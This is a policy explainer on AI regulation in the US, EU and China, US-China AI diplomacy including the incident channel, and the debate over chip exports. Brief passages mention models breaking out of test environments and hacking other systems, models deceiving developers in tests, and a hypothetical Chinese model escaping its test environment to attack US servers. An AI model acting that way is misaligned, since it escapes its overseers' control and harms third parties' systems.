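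*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's first deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

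### What three federal bills would let the government block

Three proposals from autumn 2026 would give federal oversight of AI a basis in statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from the Great American AI Act six months earlier.

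The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised without Obernolte formally signing on, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the July version. Under that version, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then have considered an emergency order to block it.

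The MONITOR Act, which the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would instead bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Independent organisations would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

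The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justified the emergency power by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". This power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months, which is several model generations at the current pace. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

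### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and regulates most AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, systems that infer employees' emotions. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, require risk management, good records and human oversight. Lighter rules require disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no special requirements.

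The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The amendment also bans apps that create fake nude images of real people, and this ban began to apply this month.

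General-purpose models have separate rules because they have too many uses to fit into a list. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt from some of these requirements unless they pose "systemic risk".

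The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold and not large by current standards. The 758 H200s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a US licence could reach it in a little over a year. The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so a developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

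A developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

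The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

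### China's rules for public AI services

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer text, images or other generated content to the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or internal business use. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an entry in the government's algorithm registry. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles the assessments and the registry, and has cleared hundreds of services.

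The assessment mainly tests content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the sample. The questions cover risks such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a second set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

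Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a hidden marker in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible or audible notice. Social media platforms must look for these markers and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, was the first Chinese national law to include a general provision on AI. The provision commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for later rules but doesn't require developers to do anything specific.

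In China, the main risks SB 53 addresses appear mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. A standards committee under the CAC published the framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version discusses loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. When the Cybersecurity Law amendments took effect, no binding Chinese rule set a compute threshold for frontier models or required developers to test for these risks before release.

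Chinese regulators still have substantial power. The CAC can block a chatbot before its public release, which no American state can do. It has used that power mainly to control what models say to the public, and a model that passes may never have been seriously tested for whether it can help someone build a weapon.

### One model in three places

Suppose a large company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to offer it as a public chatbot in California, the EU and mainland China. The example is artificial, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, but it shows when each government would get involved.

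| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice during training | None required | To the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | None required |
| Testing | Catastrophic-risk assessments of the company's own design; federal cyber tests voluntary | Evaluations and adversarial tests for systemic risk | Mainly content tests |
| Paperwork for release | Public report under SB 53 | Technical documentation; a safety report to the AI Office if the company signed the code | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
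| Serious incident | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; 72 hours in New York from January | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Usually within 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents |
| Who can stop it | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Commission | The CAC |

The EU would learn about the model first. A training run of this size passes 10^25 operations when it is 5 percent complete, and the company would know that before it started. But the company doesn't need the Commission's permission to continue the run or release the model. To stop either, the Commission would have to find a problem and act on it.

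In California the company could open the chatbot to the public immediately and publish its report the same day. It might still choose to show the model to federal officials first. It could lawfully decline, but if the officials were alarmed, the Commerce Department could respond as it did with Anthropic. The company would not know in advance what level of hacking ability would prompt that response, because the tests are classified and the framework is secret.

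China's process would probably delay the release the longest. The company would have to submit its test results and wait for the CAC, with little recourse if the regulator was slow. If the model produced illegal output after release, the company would have to stop it, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities.

If the company kept the model for its own researchers instead, it would not have to file in China, and it would not trigger the EU's rules in the usual way, by placing a model on the market. California would still receive summaries of the risks from internal use. Of the three federal bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring government tests before internal deployment. Rules on internal use matter more as companies use unreleased models to develop the next ones.

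### What a common standard could cover

All three systems require some testing and some incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That is a fair description of the rules in California, New York and the EU. A developer that complies with the EU rules has done most of what California requires, and California and the EU could recognise each other's reports without much difficulty.

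China is harder to include in an exchange of test results. Its tests have the same name as the Western ones but mostly measure different things, so Washington would learn little about catastrophic risk from today's results. The Governance Framework is more promising because it shows that Chinese officials already recognise loss of control and weapons misuse as dangers. Beijing could turn that part of the framework into a testing requirement without giving up any control over content.

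The laws define reportable incidents differently, so incident reporting is harder to align than it looks. China's four-hour deadline comes from a general rule on cybersecurity incidents, so it would apply to a model that broke into a company's network but perhaps not to one caught deceiving its developers in a test. SB 53 covers some such deception if it materially raises catastrophic risk. These laws require reports to domestic regulators, and none requires a warning to a rival government. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would need its own definition of what to report.

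Other differences are too deep for a shared standard to settle. The US Constitution's protection of speech would rule out anything like China's political content tests. To protect individual rights, the EU bans some uses of AI, including forms of social scoring and biometric surveillance, and China is unlikely to accept the same limits on the state. Liability rules differ even between the United States and the EU. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. American victims will still mostly depend on state courts applying older law, unless Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act.

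A standard that all three could adopt would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps covering a few tests for dangerous capabilities and a short list of incidents that warrant a warning. Existing regulators could apply even that standard to only some AI systems, because the AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's Interim Measures cover only services to the public. Both sets of rules could exclude the models that each government most fears the other having.

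## What governments have agreed about AI so far

The regulations above largely leave out military AI, so any limit on both the American and Chinese armed forces would have to come from an international agreement. By 6 December 2026 the two governments had affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, begun a dialogue on AI and promised to set up an incident channel. None of this is a treaty, and the two sides often describe the same meeting differently.

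### Biden and Xi, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Both governments announced afterwards that they would hold official talks on AI, which the White House said were meant to address the risks of advanced systems. The two presidents did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons or the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported before the meeting that they would.

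The United States and China held one day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department and wanted to discuss technical risks and China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, protested against US restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another session.

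That August, China's account of a meeting between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, mentioned a second round of talks "at an appropriate time". It never took place, probably mainly because of the disagreement in Geneva, where China wanted to talk about the chip controls and the Biden administration regarded them as a security measure that was not open to negotiation. The US election then left little time, and in December 2024 BIS tightened the controls again.

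Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement on AI before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this in nearly the same words, so it is the best-documented agreement on AI between the two countries.

The agreement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. AI could still process the radar data that warns of an attack or recommend a response, and a president with six minutes to decide might have little to go on besides the AI's assessment. The agreement required no change from the United States, which already had a policy of keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also has no means of verification, and one would be hard to design, since neither country would let the other examine its nuclear command systems.

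### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Schifrin's *Trump and Xi outline deal to ease U.S.-China trade war* described the result as a trade truce that left the two sides' positions mostly unchanged. Xi named AI as one of several areas where the countries could cooperate, but they announced no agreement on it. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he would visit China in April, according to the transcript *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (Senate Democrats, 2025).

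The White House presented the May 2026 visit mainly as a set of commercial deals, while Beijing emphasised a new doctrine for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared the two accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

The two presidents' only agreement on AI was that their governments would talk about it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement when asked at a routine briefing on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful the new channels would be.

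The governments also moved their AI talks from diplomats to trade negotiators. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes two working channels with Washington, one for diplomacy and one for trade. The Geneva session had used the diplomatic channel. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the trade negotiators now handle AI because they meet often and their channel is comparatively stable. This solves one problem with the Geneva process, which had no regular meetings to keep it going. But trade negotiators are unlikely to know much about testing models, and they now have to discuss AI alongside tariffs and soybeans.

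Fudan also expected the new talks to deal with export controls. So far, the Americans have kept them out.

### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

US and Chinese officials held the first AI talks of Trump's second term in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi came to the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a way to communicate, far short of a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, though Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

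At first, China did not publicly respond to the proposal. Its commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, and Trump resisted them (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials were discussing them with China (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

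Late the next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. China has been positive about the process since, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's endorsement on 28 September.

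White House science adviser Michael Kratsios quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The next exchange under the dialogue was due by November. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

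It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But the two presidents would not compare test methods themselves, and neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting of officials or testing specialists.

The Shenzhen meeting was friendly, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained. The Commerce Department had announced its remote-access rule three days earlier.

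### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| September: the dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To help prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" |
| November: guardrails | "At least minimum guardrails" | No mention |
| November: human control | A human involved in any major military operation | AI always under human control; no mention of military decisions |

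The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese officials have mostly continued to say "AI", as Wang Yi did when he briefed reporters after the summit (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only for Trump's (Guangming Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

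The administration uses "superintelligence" much more broadly than researchers, who normally reserve the word for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. This difference could lead to disputes over an agreement's scope. If an agreement covered "SI incidents", an American official could take that to include a chatbot that helps someone hack a power station, while a Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting a similar incident could say that no superintelligence was involved.

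The phrase "minimum guardrails" is Trump's, from an interview with NBC on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least that much, and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. The two positions are compatible only if the guardrails are very weak, and treating the phrase as a commitment would be a mistake.

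The reported agreement on military AI is more specific, but the public evidence for it is almost entirely Bessent's word. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary's interview with CNBC on 20 November, in which Bessent described the agreement in three different ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
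- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target. The second would allow that drone to act alone if the attack was not "major". The third seems to cover only the start of an operation, so a commander could approve an offensive and then leave AI to choose all the targets.

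In the Chinese account, Xi asks both countries to work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said, but it is a general appeal, and the account reports no agreement about armed forces. The presidents may well have agreed on more in private. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

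### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, but the governments have announced little beyond its existence. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose an unreleased model at a Chinese company escapes its test environment and begins breaking into servers in Texas. American analysts can see that the attack comes from China and may conclude that the Chinese military is behind it. The best argument for having the channel is that a quick call from Beijing could prevent this dangerous misunderstanding. But the two governments would need to settle several things in advance for that call to happen.

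The two governments would need a threshold for an alert. Bessent's proposal used the phrase "national security event", which each government would interpret in its own favour. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, such as a certain number of computers affected abroad, or a developer losing control of a model for more than an hour. A list of examples might be enough to begin with.

Each government would also need staff on duty at all times who can understand a technical report. The negotiators so far have come from the US Treasury, the US trade representative's office and China's trade team. Employees of the company would probably learn of the incident first, followed by a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China once the company reports it. Neither government has named an office to run the channel or said how a company's report would reach it.

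Nothing published so far requires the country that raises an alert to answer questions afterwards, or the country that receives one to hold off on retaliation. In the example, American defenders would want technical details to help them recognise the model's activity, and would want the company to shut it down. The company might fear revealing how its model works, and Beijing might worry that Washington would use the admission to justify more chip controls.

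In many incidents, it would also be unclear who was responsible. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the developer may know nothing about it and have no way to switch the model off. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported that the Americans wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That would help more in this case than a line of communication between governments, but the two sides have not announced it.

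Even a well-designed communication channel fails if one side doesn't answer. The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel matters most for incidents during a political crisis, when a government is also most tempted to stay silent.

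Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, and mentions no plans for AI. A wider G20 agreement on AI is unlikely, because the United States is the host and, as Stan notes, has asked the group not to govern the technology. In Shenzhen, the two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship. That plan could include the details of the channel, though neither government has said it will.

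### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss such findings. Its first two sessions are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

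Neither UN body can make rules, inspect a company or demand information, and both cover only non-military AI. The United States still objects to them. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China supports both bodies and prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries.

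American scientists can serve on the panel whatever their government thinks of it. The larger problem is that most of the evidence about frontier models is held by a few companies, so the panel has to rely on what those companies choose to publish or share.

China is also building its own organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries share AI technology and align their rules and technical standards. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Access to models and computing power is probably the main attraction for countries without their own frontier developers.

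The original proposal would not let the organisation restrict models or inspect data centres. Washington has shown no interest in joining and would probably see membership as the "global governance" that Kratsios rejects. The organisation could matter if its members adopt Chinese technical standards, but that would affect who sells them AI more than how safe the AI is.

### Summits and military declarations

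Governments have also signed a series of declarations, at general AI summits and at separate meetings on military AI. The United States and China have often ended up on different sides:

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park AI summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| US-led declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Signed | Did not sign |
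| Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

None of these documents is legally binding, and none has a procedure for dealing with a country that ignores it. The most useful is probably the Bletchley declaration, which gave later talks a shared starting point. In it, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summits then moved away from catastrophic risk. The New Delhi meeting put more emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI, which helps to explain why both the United States and China could sign.

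Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also made voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model unless they could reduce the risk. California and the EU later turned parts of those commitments into law, making those parts binding on most of the companies.

The military declarations call on governments to test their systems, train the people who use them and comply with the law of war. An early American draft of the November 2023 declaration called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that passage. The military meetings have since lost support. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

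### The one AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify its Framework Convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' AI, but can choose how. People harmed by an AI system must have some way to complain.

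The convention legally binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems but can't fine anyone. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

It adds little to what the EU's AI Act requires of frontier developers, including American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. The Act currently constrains frontier AI more than all the international agreements combined.

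### Autonomous weapons

A binding rule on military AI is most likely to come from the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The treaty already has separate protocols that restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and members could add one on autonomous weapons.

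On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

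The members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. China has said for years that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features that an "unacceptable" weapon would have, including that nobody could stop it once launched and that it could learn to exceed its operators' expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would not restrict China's own programmes.

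A new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it. It would also cover battlefield weapons, so it would mostly exclude the general-purpose models that Bessent and He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, have been discussing.

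## Two American cases: withhold the chips or sell them

No international agreement limits how fast China develops frontier AI, so Washington's main influence over its progress is still the supply of chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, are the best-known advocates on this question, and both want America to stay ahead of China in AI. Amodei thinks selling China advanced chips would give up that lead, while Huang thinks refusing to sell them helps build a Chinese rival. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of scarce computing power.

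### The case for withholding chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Many people took this as proof that the export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more.

The argument starts from the falling cost of training. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold a year, and thought DeepSeek's savings were roughly on that trend. But developers use the savings to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips. If a new method halves the cost of a $10 million model, they still spend the $10 million and get a better model. Their competitors soon learn the method too. If one developer has ten times as many chips as another, the new method helps both and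 the gap is still tenfold.

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including some bought before the rules changed and some probably smuggled. Amodei reasoned that a country can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He concluded that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

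If China got the chips anyway, both countries would have extremely powerful AI. Amodei feared that China would then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China did not get them, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei said they might then use it to build even better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese "military dominance" without denying China the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

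The fullest case for withholding chips is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. It says China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that Chinese developers lack compute and the money to pay for it. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting gaps in the controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. If Washington stopped both, the paper says, America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

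Anthropic wants that lead for military reasons, for safety and for negotiation. The paper reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have had first use of its ability to find and combine software flaws. The safety reason is that companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests, and governments hesitate to impose them. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when America has a "large capabilities advantage".

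Amodei has since changed position on the speed of AI development, but not on chips. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down and for democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again paired coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls".

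These positions are more compatible than they may appear. A developer that is a year ahead can spend four months on safety work and still be ahead, but one that is only two months ahead can't. On this view, the controls provide the lead that makes a slowdown possible.

Washington think tanks and Congress have made similar arguments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wanted to keep China from using American and allied computing power for military advantage, and to make America other countries' preferred AI partner. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". America would sell China only chips slightly better than those China could make in volume, and would aim to hold China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's.

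By December 2026 the mood in the Senate was harsher. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use America's own AI technology against it.

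The weakest step in the case is the inference from better models to military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Amodei's own reasoning makes this harder to answer. If China's industrial base would be decisive when the two countries had equal AI, it would presumably still count for a lot when America was a year ahead. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's target is a lead of one or two years, and nobody knows how much of that advantage would remain with the shorter lead.

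### The case for selling them

The Senate Banking Committee summoned Jensen Huang to explain how his chips had reached China. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), given to the committee on 3 December, sets out three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology; America should get the best chips before anyone else, and in larger numbers; and open models are important to America's freedom to innovate. Huang did not explicitly ask the senators to allow more sales to China.

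He was more direct in May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the motivation and government support to develop faster.

His argument depends on how programmers choose chips. Most AI software relies on Nvidia's CUDA, and switching to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting code and working with immature tools. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to switch. If Washington bans the sale, the company has to switch, and it then finds Huawei's bugs, trains engineers on Huawei's system and pays for Huawei's next chip. That makes switching easier for the next customer. Eventually Huawei could offer a decent chip with decent software to buyers in Indonesia or Brazil, who would never have considered it otherwise.

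David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used this reasoning to defend sales of the H20 in July 2025. He did not want to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with a weaker chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more crudely that month that America should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips for itself.

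Sales also pay for research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China, including Hong Kong, and spent about $13 billion on research and development worldwide. Supporters of sales say that giving up the Chinese market would leave Nvidia with less to spend on staying ahead and Huawei with more.

The case for selling is therefore strongest for a chip that is clearly behind the best American chips but better than Huawei's. China would gain some computing power, but Huawei would lose customers, and American developers would move on to faster chips. The H200 fits this description fairly well, since Rubin will leave it two generations behind.

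Official policy documents support this case less than its advocates' speeches do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full American "technology stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also calls for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries and recommends checking where exported chips are. The plan therefore supports selling chips to Saudi Arabia much more than it supports selling them to China.

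The January 2026 rule on the H200 also gives few reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not mention Huawei, Chinese self-sufficiency or keeping developers on American software. It did explain that the conditions on sales were meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Those conditions fit poorly with Huang's argument, because Nvidia would have to meet most of China's demand to keep Huawei short of customers, and BIS capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

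### Would China become self-sufficient anyway?

Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund for semiconductors, years before the controls. China wanted independence in chips when it could still buy them freely, so selling them to it again is unlikely to change that goal.

Opponents of the controls reply that subsidies can't fully replace customers. Before 2022 the Chinese state could pay a company to design an AI chip, but it had trouble getting anyone to use it, and the controls created that demand. This argument is plausible, and the controls probably did speed up the development of Huawei's software and chip designs.

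Huang's argument for selling depends on what limits Huawei's output. If the limit is demand, each H200 that Nvidia sells in China replaces a Huawei Ascend, and the argument holds. If the limit is manufacturing, Huawei sells every chip it can get made whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and the H200s add to China's total. Anthropic thinks manufacturing is the limit, because China can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. The case for selling would therefore be stronger if China solved those problems. Moolenaar's threshold allows for this, because it would let America sell better chips as China's own improved.

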